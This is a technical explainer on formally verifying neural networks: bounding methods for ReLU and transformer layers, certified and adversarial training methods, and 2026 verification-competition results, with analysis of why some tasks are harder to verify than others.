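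A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refutations do not show that 662 sentences can fool the classifiers. A box around seven sentences in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, about a billion, and most of them are far from all seven sentences. Casadio and colleagues reduce this wasted space by rotating the data before constructing the boxes. In two dimensions, the smallest upright box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a square, but after a 45-degree rotation it shrinks to the line between the two points.

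### How many real sentences does a box contain?

A very small box is easy to verify but may contain no sentence except the original. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues generated new variations of the sentences and counted how many fell inside at least one box. The table gives their results for classifiers with ordinary training. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds.

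| Dataset and type of box | Boxes proved by ERAN | New variations inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, around word-level variations | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical, radius 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical, radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical, around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

On the medical data, the smallest boxes contained only 10 of 11,209 new variations, so the 97.86% result is little more than a test of individual sentences. Boxes around rephrasings did much better than boxes with a fixed radius of 0.05, although both contained about the same share of new variations.

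The last column probably overstates how much real text the proofs cover. It counts variations inside any box, including boxes that ERAN could not verify. The new variations also came partly from the same rules that produced the boxes, and real users will phrase things in ways that no rule generated.

Better verifiers can prove robustness on more of the boxes. With a classifier trained to be robust on the medical boxes around rephrasings, ERAN proved 57.36% of those boxes, the complete verifier Marabou 82.24%, and α,β-CROWN 88.41%. This contradicts a statement elsewhere in the same paper that Marabou's kind of method proves more than α,β-CROWN.

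A box can also contain sentences that belong to the other class. When asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If this sentence's embedding lies in a verified box, the classifier must misclassify it. The safeNLP properties would not reveal the problem, because they concern only one class, and a classifier that put every sentence in that class would satisfy all 1,080 of them.

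The proofs also do not cover Sentence-BERT. If it maps an unusual phrasing to a point outside the box, the proof does not apply to that phrasing. Verifying the whole system would require verifying Sentence-BERT too, which is a transformer thousands of times larger than the classifier.

### Products, softmax and normalisation

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is the sum of the products of the entries of q_i and k_j, usually divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns token i's scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

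w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …).

The output for token i is the sum of all the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight w_j.

In the ReLU networks described so far, a layer multiplies varying quantities only by fixed weights. Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and all of these vary with the input. To enclose a product xy between linear bounds, a verifier can use the fact that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives the lower bound

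xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

With u_y as the largest value of y, the same argument for (x − l_x)(u_y − y) gives an upper bound:

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

For x in [0, 2] and y in [1, 3], these become x ≤ xy ≤ 3x. At the centre of the region, where x is 1 and y is 2, the product is 2 and the bounds are 1 and 3. The largest error of either bound is the width of x's range times the width of y's range, which is 4 here. Halving one range therefore halves this error, but no finite number of splits removes it. A ReLU needs only one split, at zero, because it is linear on each side.

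Softmax brings back the dependency problem. Suppose there are two tokens, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds exp(s₁) between 0.37 and 2.72 and the sum of the two exponentials between 0.74 and 5.44, so the first token's weight, which is their quotient, could be anything from 0.07 to 3.69. But a softmax weight can't exceed 1, and the true range is 0.12 to 0.88. The computed bounds are too loose because exp(s₁) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the verifier first rewrites the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), interval arithmetic gives the exact range.

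Transformers usually also normalise each token's numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This adds squares, a square root and another division. The bounds on the division become very loose if the computed range of the standard deviation comes close to zero.

### Splitting functions other than the ReLU

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound to functions of this kind. Its method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB splits the range [l, u] of an input to a nonlinear function at a point p, giving [l, p] and [p, u]. If several functions share that input, one split tightens the bounds on all of them.

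The middle of the range is often a poor place to split. For a ReLU with inputs in [−1, 3], splitting at 1 leaves the neuron unstable in one part, while splitting at 0 makes it stable in both. For each kind of function in a network, GenBaB precomputes the split points that leave the smallest total gap between the upper and lower bounds and stores them in a lookup table. This took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and the same table works for every image.

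GenBaB also has to choose which quantity to split. During the first bounding pass, it saves linear bounds on each candidate in terms of the network's inputs. To estimate the effect of a split, it updates only the relaxations directly after the candidate, then substitutes the saved bounds instead of working back through all the earlier layers.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers with one or two layers, using CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation radius of 1/255. They removed images that CROWN alone could verify or that an attack could break, which left 300. α,β-CROWN verified 22 of these without splitting and 242 with GenBaB. DeepT, a zonotope verifier designed for transformers, verified two, though it might also have verified some of the easier images that were removed.

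Most of this gain came from ordinary ReLU splits. When the search split only the transformers' ReLU layers, it proved 235 of the 300, and also splitting the other functions added seven more.

GenBaB helped much more on a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons each, where it raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100. But it helped little on two small LSTMs for CIFAR-10, where the number rose from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 out of 100. LSTMs contain no ReLUs and process a sequence step by step, multiplying varying quantities at each step. Given the small gains, these products probably remain a bottleneck even when the verifier can split them.

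### Vision transformers in the competition

The α,β-CROWN team turned this work into a competition benchmark with two vision transformers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and divides each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both models classify about 60% of test images correctly. Each has three attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side. To make the models easier to verify, the team replaced the usual normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it uses fixed numbers.

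The designers again removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify or that an attack could break, and kept 100 for each network. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200 images in 2026, at a radius of 1/255 and with 100 seconds per image. Another tool reported verifying all 200, a result examined in a later section.

### Language models

Proofs about language models are at an earlier stage. In the review by Casadio and colleagues, the largest text networks that deterministic methods had verified were transformers with about a million parameters. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage.

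*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests much larger models. It uses zonotopes to check whether small changes to the embeddings can alter the output of two models. BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, classifies text as positive or negative. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 50,257.

These certificates are not strict proofs. The method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment, and some certificates were wrong when the factor was 1.5. With a factor of 2, no certificate was wrong in any of the 450 tests, but the main certified share at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. That radius is also so small that the box probably contains no other token's embedding, in which case the certificate covers no other text.

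Other researchers change what they verify. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes around embeddings to certify fairness. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes the part of GPT-2 that carries out one task and replaces pieces of it with short programs that a logic solver can check. It also replaces softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative. The proof can be exact, but it covers only this modified part of GPT-2 on a declared set of inputs.

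Memory is another obstacle. GPT-2 represents a 1,000-token text as 768,000 numbers at each layer. If every token may vary, bounding each of those numbers by a linear function of all the inputs takes about 590 billion coefficients, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. A verifier can compute the coefficients in batches, but standard implementations need the network's weights and the current batch to fit on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) addresses this with techniques developers use to train large models across several GPUs, though the added memory does not make the bounds tighter.

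The language models that people use are far larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2.3 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. Attention also makes verification harder, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens. Each attention head computes 256 scores for 16 patches and up to a million for 1,000 tokens.

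Even a proof about GPT-3's next token would guarantee little about a whole answer, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Verifying a reply therefore resembles verifying a vehicle's whole trip. Also, no one can write "the answer is truthful" as a list of inequalities on the outputs.

### Statistical guarantees

For models of this size, researchers often settle for statistical guarantees. The randomised smoothing methods that Casadio and colleagues list work on models with roughly 100 million to a billion parameters, and they typically run the model on thousands of noisy copies of each input. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, estimate robustness without access to a model's parameters, so their method also works on models whose weights are private.

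Two competition tools, NNV and its successor n2v, include conformal methods, which NNV's developers say scale better to large networks. In a simple version, the tool runs the network on 999 random inputs from the permitted box and records the worst output. The chance that one more random input gives a worse output is then at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the network's architecture.

That guarantee concerns random inputs, but an attacker looks for the worst one. If counterexamples fill a millionth of the box, 999 random inputs will all miss them about 99.9% of the time. Under the competition's rules, a "holds" answer based on such a method gets the same score as a proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample.

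## Does the way a network is trained make it easier to verify?

Training can matter as much as the choice of verifier. Salman and colleagues ran an exact solver on two MNIST networks of the same size, at a radius of 0.1. The solver left about 18% of test images undecided on the network trained on adversarial examples, but none on the network trained for tight bounds. Training for tight bounds, known as certified training, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and much of the research aims to reduce that loss.

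### Training on attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the correct class clearly outscores the others. For a correct class c, the usual loss is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(f_j − f_c)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes j. Ordinary training computes this loss at the training image itself. Adversarial training first runs an attack such as projected gradient descent, and then lowers the loss at the input that the attack finds.

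A verifier may be unable to prove a network robust even if the network was trained to resist attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained five such networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. One of the MNIST networks withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 98.97% of images at a radius of 0.1. They then tried to verify the first ten images for each network, with 1,000 seconds per image, and obtained no proofs. Ten images is a small sample, since a network that was provable on a fifth of its images would fail on all ten about one time in nine. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the same result on all five networks.

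Adversarial training relies on attacks, which evaluate a network only at individual points, so it does nothing directly to tighten a verifier's bounds. In the toy steering network, ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y) equals x + 2y throughout the original input region, so any attack there gets the same outputs from both forms. But interval arithmetic gives [0, 22] for the first form and the exact range, [6, 16], for the second.

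Adversarial training can make a small network easier to verify than ordinary training does. In Salman and colleagues' tests at a radius of 0.03, the exact solver left less than 2% of images undecided after adversarial training, compared with 28% after ordinary training.

### Training on intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, includes a simple verifier in the training loop. For each training image, it works as follows:

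1. Describe the permitted box by its centre μ and its half-width r, which is ε for every pixel.
2. At each linear layer, replace μ by Wμ + b and r by |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. At each ReLU, replace negative ends of the intervals with zero.
3. At the output, subtract the highest possible score of each wrong class from the lowest possible score of the correct class.
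4. Compute the loss from these worst-case differences, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Suppose there are two classes, with intervals of [2, 4] for the correct class and [1, 3] for the other. At the centres of the intervals, the correct class leads by 1 and the loss is 0.31. In the worst case, it trails by 1 and the loss is 1.31. Training can reduce the worst-case loss by moving the intervals apart or by making them narrower. Once the correct class leads every wrong class even in the worst case, interval arithmetic alone proves the image robust.

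Starting with the full radius tends to go wrong. The intervals grow from layer to layer, and a new network can easily narrow them by ignoring its input, which makes it useless as a classifier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how Gowal and colleagues dealt with this. They raised the radius gradually to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. Meanwhile they shifted the weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss, using

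κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver,

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Here L_clean is the loss at the unaltered image and L_ver is the loss from the intervals. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals from growing too quickly and by adding a penalty that stabilises the early stages.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Melis and colleagues report that methods that train on tighter relaxations, such as CROWN, consistently do worse than those that train on interval arithmetic, even though interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds of any method in common use.

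One explanation, credited to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise, partly because it can jump when the weights change slightly. For example, for a neuron with an input range of [−2, u], CROWN's rule sets the slope of the lower line to 0 if u is just below 2 and to 1 if u is 2 or more. A tiny increase in u can therefore drop the lower bound on the neuron's output from 0 to −2. Gradient-based training relies on small changes in the weights having small effects, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

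Another part of the explanation is that the network adapts to the bounds. Mao, Müller, Fischer and Vechev found in 2024 that interval training makes interval bounds tighter, while training with other relaxations does not. In the steering example, interval training would favour x + 2y over the equivalent difference of two neurons, because the difference produces wider intervals. But many useful functions depend on terms that partly cancel, and interval training penalises them even when the network is robust.

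If jumps in the loss are the main obstacle, smoothing the loss should make tighter bounds usable. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) takes this approach. The advantage of interval bounds may therefore come from how networks are currently optimised, and might not last.

### Mixing the attack loss and the interval loss

The loss at an input found by an attack, L_adv, is never higher than the true worst-case loss, because the attack may have missed the worst input. The interval loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, a method that De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, trains on a weighted average of the two:

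L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

Suppose the true worst-case loss is 0.5, the attack finds 0.4, and the intervals give 3. With α = 0.05, the weighted average is 0.53, much closer to the true loss than the interval loss is. The average is not a guaranteed bound, but it doesn't have to be, because it only guides training and a sound verifier checks the finished network.

The best value of α, the weight on the interval loss, can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 with a related method on TinyImageNet. As α fell, accuracy rose both on ordinary images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once α was too small to keep the network's robustness provable.

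SABR, from Müller and colleagues, makes a similar compromise by shrinking the box. It runs an attack, draws a smaller box around the input the attack finds, and computes the interval loss over only that box. The smaller box produces less overestimation, but it can miss the worst input.

Two methods from 2026 also use a "teacher", a network that has already undergone adversarial training. In AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, the new network is trained to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. This replaces the attack loss in the formula above. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, whereas the teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the target difference between their scores is log 9, about 2.2. In CC-DIST, from *Learning Better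 Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the new network is instead trained to match the teacher's internal features.

The table compares the adversarially trained teachers with the AD-CERT networks that learned from them. The architecture is the same in each row, and the three percentages are accuracy on ordinary images, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher | AD-CERT network |
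|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 / about 0 | 99.25 / 98.55 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 / about 0 | 98.85 / 94.64 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 / about 0 | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 41.99 / about 0 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 / about 0 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |

The zeros are based on only the ten images per network described above, but the change is still large. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the new network is slightly easier to attack than its teacher, but a verifier can prove nearly all of its robustness. Ordinary accuracy falls by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

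A network can also withstand attacks on more images than another network but be provably robust on fewer. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST with their own settings on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it withstood attacks on more images than AD-CERT did (69.97% against 68.38%), but its certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower. The settings may have favoured AD-CERT, since CC-DIST's published certified accuracy is 64.60%, almost five points higher than in this test.

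### Training for stable neurons

Training can also target the cause of the case explosion directly. Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty for unstable neurons to the loss. For a neuron whose input ranges from l to u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The penalty is close to 1 for a clearly unstable range such as [−2, 4] and close to −1 for a stable one such as [1, 4]. It changes smoothly between these values, so training can push a neuron's range to one side of zero. A neuron can be active for one image and inactive for another without penalty, as long as it doesn't switch within either image's box.

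Xiao and colleagues found that setting many weights to zero alone made some intractable verification problems tractable. Adding the stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. They designed the penalty to work with many training methods and verifiers, so a developer can add it to adversarial training without adopting an interval loss.

Certified training seems to have a similar effect without a separate penalty. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found that certified networks have sparser activations, meaning more of their neurons output zero. A neuron that outputs zero throughout the box is stable. Consistent with this, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer solver needed fewer than two cases per image on an MNIST network trained to minimise a guaranteed bound.

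### How much accuracy does certified training cost?

The next table gives the best recent results on harder images. Each entry shows accuracy on ordinary images, followed by certified accuracy. The two retuned rows are for the networks used in the 2026 competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, and their figures come from Ladner and colleagues. The other figures come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network that most researchers in this area use.

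| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only (IBP) | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned, CNN-7 | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |
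| MTL-IBP, retuned, wider CNN-7 | 85.37 / 60.28 | 57.74 / 34.60 | 41.89 / 28.35 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuning MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points and ordinary accuracy by 4.7. The retuned CNN-7 beats the newer AD-CERT on both measures. Mao and colleagues had already found that much of the apparent advantage of recent methods disappears when older ones are tuned equally carefully.

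Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single results is misleading because every method can trade some ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran an automated search over 300 settings for each method and benchmark, and kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. SABR tended to do best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods they compared, including plain interval training, had settings in the best set. They conclude that there has been little progress at this larger radius since interval training began. This is consistent with the table, where certified accuracy at 8/255 varies by little more than one point across all the ReLU networks.

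These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings for their main comparison by looking at results on the test images, as many researchers do, to match earlier work. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning instead, every method did worse on the test images. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

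SortNet, the exception at 8/255, doesn't use ReLUs. Its design guarantees that changing every input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no permitted change can alter the decision, so running the network once is enough to prove robustness. SortNet does well at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but poorly at smaller radii, so it isn't a general replacement for certified training.

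### When verification becomes the bottleneck

Certified training does not make every proof easy. When Kaulen tested the retuned networks to build the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, and the timeouts were very uneven:

| Dataset and radius | CNN-7 | Wider CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
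| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wider network has higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the standard network. It could still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier timed out on some images before deciding whether they were robust. If all of those images were robust, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.61% and the standard network's would be 72.62%.

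Fewer runs timed out at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, even though a larger box is harder to verify for any given network. The two radii used different networks, and training for 8/255 probably produced much tighter intervals. The lower ordinary accuracy at that radius fits this explanation.

For the competition, Kaulen took ten queries from each network and set a limit of about six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN had previously settled four of the ten queries from each network within 100 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 properties, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. SuperSimple proved none but found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN.

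Besides improving verifiers, researchers can train networks that need less verification. Kaulen and colleagues recommend this, and they question raising certified accuracy by giving the verifier ever more time. In their CIFAR-10 tests, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change which settings performed best. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although the paper describes the overall saving as more than tenfold.

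### One architecture, three kinds of training

The competition's CORA benchmark varies the training method but keeps the same architecture, with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs each. Its designers used ordinary training, interval training, and set-based training, which propagates zonotopes instead of boxes. They trained a network with each method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), producing nine networks. The time limit averages 30 seconds per instance to encourage fast verification.

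Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools each proved 25 of the 180 instances and refuted 127. Their list of individual results doesn't name the network for each instance, but its order may indicate how the network was trained. There are only 60 different properties, so each applies to three networks, presumably one for each kind of training. Among the last 60 instances, the tools together proved six properties, each the third in a group of three. If the list cycles through the kinds of training, all six proofs are for networks trained the same way. Set-based training is the most likely candidate because the benchmark's description mentions it third.

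The earlier instances fit this pattern. Vibecheck's other 20 proofs are all among the first 60 instances, and one network would have exactly 20 of those. If this reading is right, one kind of training produced nearly all the provable robustness in the benchmark, probably the kind that uses tighter bounds than interval bounds. That would be evidence against the view that looser bounds always train better, although a different order in the list would change the conclusion.

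The middle 60 instances all have counterexamples. They probably make up one complete dataset, in which case none of the three kinds of training made the network robust around any of the 20 images tested.

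## Why are some tasks harder to verify than others?

In 2026 the best verifiers settled every aircraft, malware and chatbot query in the competition's regular track, but they left a fifth of the CIFAR-100 images undecided and produced no proofs for German traffic signs. The table uses results from Ladner and colleagues to compare 15 tasks, ordered by the size of each task's largest network. The last two columns give the number of instances settled, with the number of proofs in brackets. SuperSimple never splits a case, so its column shows how many instances an attack and bounds settle without a search.

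| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average limit (seconds) | Best tool | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 27 | 80 of 80 (68) | – |
| Chatbot questions (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 | 1,080 of 1,080 (418) | 823 (161) |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 186 of 186 (139) | 92 (54) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 123 of 200 (123) | – |
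| Taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | 900 | 60 of 60 (59) | 15 (14) |
| Sheared digits | 342,000–855,000 | about 8 | 300 | 72 of 72 (64) | 61 (53) |
| MalBeWare | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100 | 150 of 150 (121) | 149 (120) |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 | 36 of 45 (0) | – |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 178 of 200 (139) | 35 (0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 160 of 200 (127) | 33 (0) |
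| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 210 | 99 of 100 (93) | – |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 600 | 32 of 32 (20) | – |
| Following a car (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 1,030 | 20 of 21 (8) | – |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 1,200 | 18 of 18 (18) | – |
| Challenging Certified Training | not given | 3,072 or more | 360 | 38 of 60 (27) | 11 (0) |

A dash means the results do not list SuperSimple for that task, probably because it settled no instances. The vision transformer row omits one tool's report of 200 proofs, which the next section examines.

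The table's rows are not comparable samples. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could prove, which largely explains SuperSimple's lack of proofs on the first two. Instances in Challenging Certified Training were chosen by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. Time limits range from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, while many others were trained without such bounds. Some tasks also have only one network, so all 200 TinyImageNet instances test the same classifier. The table can therefore rule out simple explanations, but supporting one requires comparisons that hold most other factors fixed.

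### Parameter count

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. On the four tasks with the largest networks, from MetaRoom to VGG-16, the best tools settled 169 of 171 instances. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, but 77 of their 200 instances remained unsolved. The drone network has 275 parameters, and only two tools proved anything about it.

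VGG-16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties differ in how many randomly chosen pixel values can change, from one to all 150,528. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

The properties that vary a single pixel value are much smaller problems than the network's size suggests. VGG-16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs. In its first layer, each neuron takes input from a 3 by 3 patch of pixels and there are 64 filters, so one pixel value affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of 3.2 million neurons. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but across the whole network one value can affect only about 3% of the ReLUs. The verifier can treat the others as constants. The affected ReLUs all depend on the same number, so splitting that number's range quickly narrows the range of each one.

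That does not explain the proofs in which every pixel varies. A very small radius would leave most neurons stable, but the benchmark's description does not give the radius for these proofs. The instances that three of the four tools missed probably have many varying pixels.

Parameter counts are also misleading for the two-level lattice networks. Each network computes a combination of minimums and maximums of at most 64 linear functions of two inputs. Its natural form has many parallel paths, but the designer stacked these into one fully connected network so that more tools could read it. Most of the weights in the resulting matrices are zeros, which still count as parameters.

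Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested size more directly. They built networks that are robust by a mathematical argument, so the right answer is known in advance. In one design, each input x first passes through

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals the constant t whenever x lies between a and b. If the permitted box lies inside those limits, everything after this step receives a constant, however large the rest of the network is. Four verifiers could process these networks, and each proved all five instances in 4 to 6 seconds on average.

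Size does affect the time and memory needed to bound each case. It does not determine how many cases there are.

### Looseness and margin

Let m be the margin, the smallest amount by which the network satisfies the property anywhere in the region. Let g be the looseness, the difference between m and the verifier's lower bound on m. The verifier can prove the property without splitting exactly when g is less than m.

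The one-input network used earlier to introduce branch and bound has a true maximum of 0.5, and its linear relaxation gives a bound of 0.75, so the gap g is 0.25. Proving that the output stays below 0.8 takes no splits, because the margin m is 0.3, which exceeds g. Proving that it stays below 0.6 over the same region takes one split, because m is then 0.1, less than g. Anything that makes a task harder must increase g, reduce m, or make each split less effective at reducing g.

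### How many inputs vary

The number of varying inputs mainly affects how much each split tightens the bounds. The looseness of the bounds falls roughly in proportion to the width of the input ranges, so halving the margin can require 2^d times as many boxes for d inputs. This is manageable for a few inputs, but with thousands the verifier has to split neurons instead.

The competition results fit the idea that tasks are easier to verify when fewer inputs vary. On the six tasks with about eight varying inputs or fewer, the best tools settled 450 of 451 instances, including some for networks with tens of millions of parameters. An older survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), made an ACAS Xu property faster to check by fixing three of the network's five inputs at single values.

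Having many inputs doesn't always make a task hard, however. MalBeWare has about 4,000 and SuperSimple settled all but one of its instances. One reason may be that a network can depend strongly on a few inputs and hardly at all on the rest. Troxell and colleagues measure this with an effective gradient dimension. If g₁, …, g_d are the rates at which the margin changes with each input, it is

(|g₁| + … + |g_d|)² / (g₁² + … + g_d²),

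averaged over sample points in the box. For rates of 3, 4 and 0 it is 49/25, or about 2. If r inputs matter equally and the others not at all, it is r.

They computed this for oval21, a set of small convolutional image classifiers. Seven consecutive instances had values above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove each of them. All instances in a set of fully connected MNIST classifiers had values below 500. This is an association in a small group of instances, but it is consistent with the argument about splitting.

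### Adding unstable neurons to the same network

The nearest thing to a controlled experiment on difficulty comes from ReluSplitter, the tool that adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, describe how it works. Take a neuron whose input z is always positive, and choose a number τ inside z's range. ReluSplitter replaces the neuron with two new ones,

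a = ReLU(z − τ) and b = ReLU(τ − z),

and a third in the next layer that computes ReLU(a − b + τ). Since a − b always equals z − τ, the third neuron outputs z, just as the original did. ReluSplitter can also multiply a and b by constants and undo this in the next layer.

In their example, z runs from 3 to 7 and τ is 4.5. The input to a then runs from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input to b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. This raises the number of unstable neurons in the small network from two to four, and the number of possible cases from 4 to 16. The bounds also get looser. A verifier could previously carry z forward exactly, but if it relaxes a and b separately with linear bounds, the best upper bound with the same slope is z + 0.94.

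Li and Nguyen started with instances that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. They also built a control version of each network, with the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability. The table gives solving times relative to the original network for the two verifiers that they ran on all four benchmarks. (The paper reports each ratio minus one.)

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, median | Rewritten, maximum |
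|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.6 | 1.10 | 150 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.4 | 1.29 | 66 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 3.0 | 1.87 | 26 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.8 | 2.63 | 46 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.2 | 1.06 | 186 |
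| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.9 | 1.88 | 79 |

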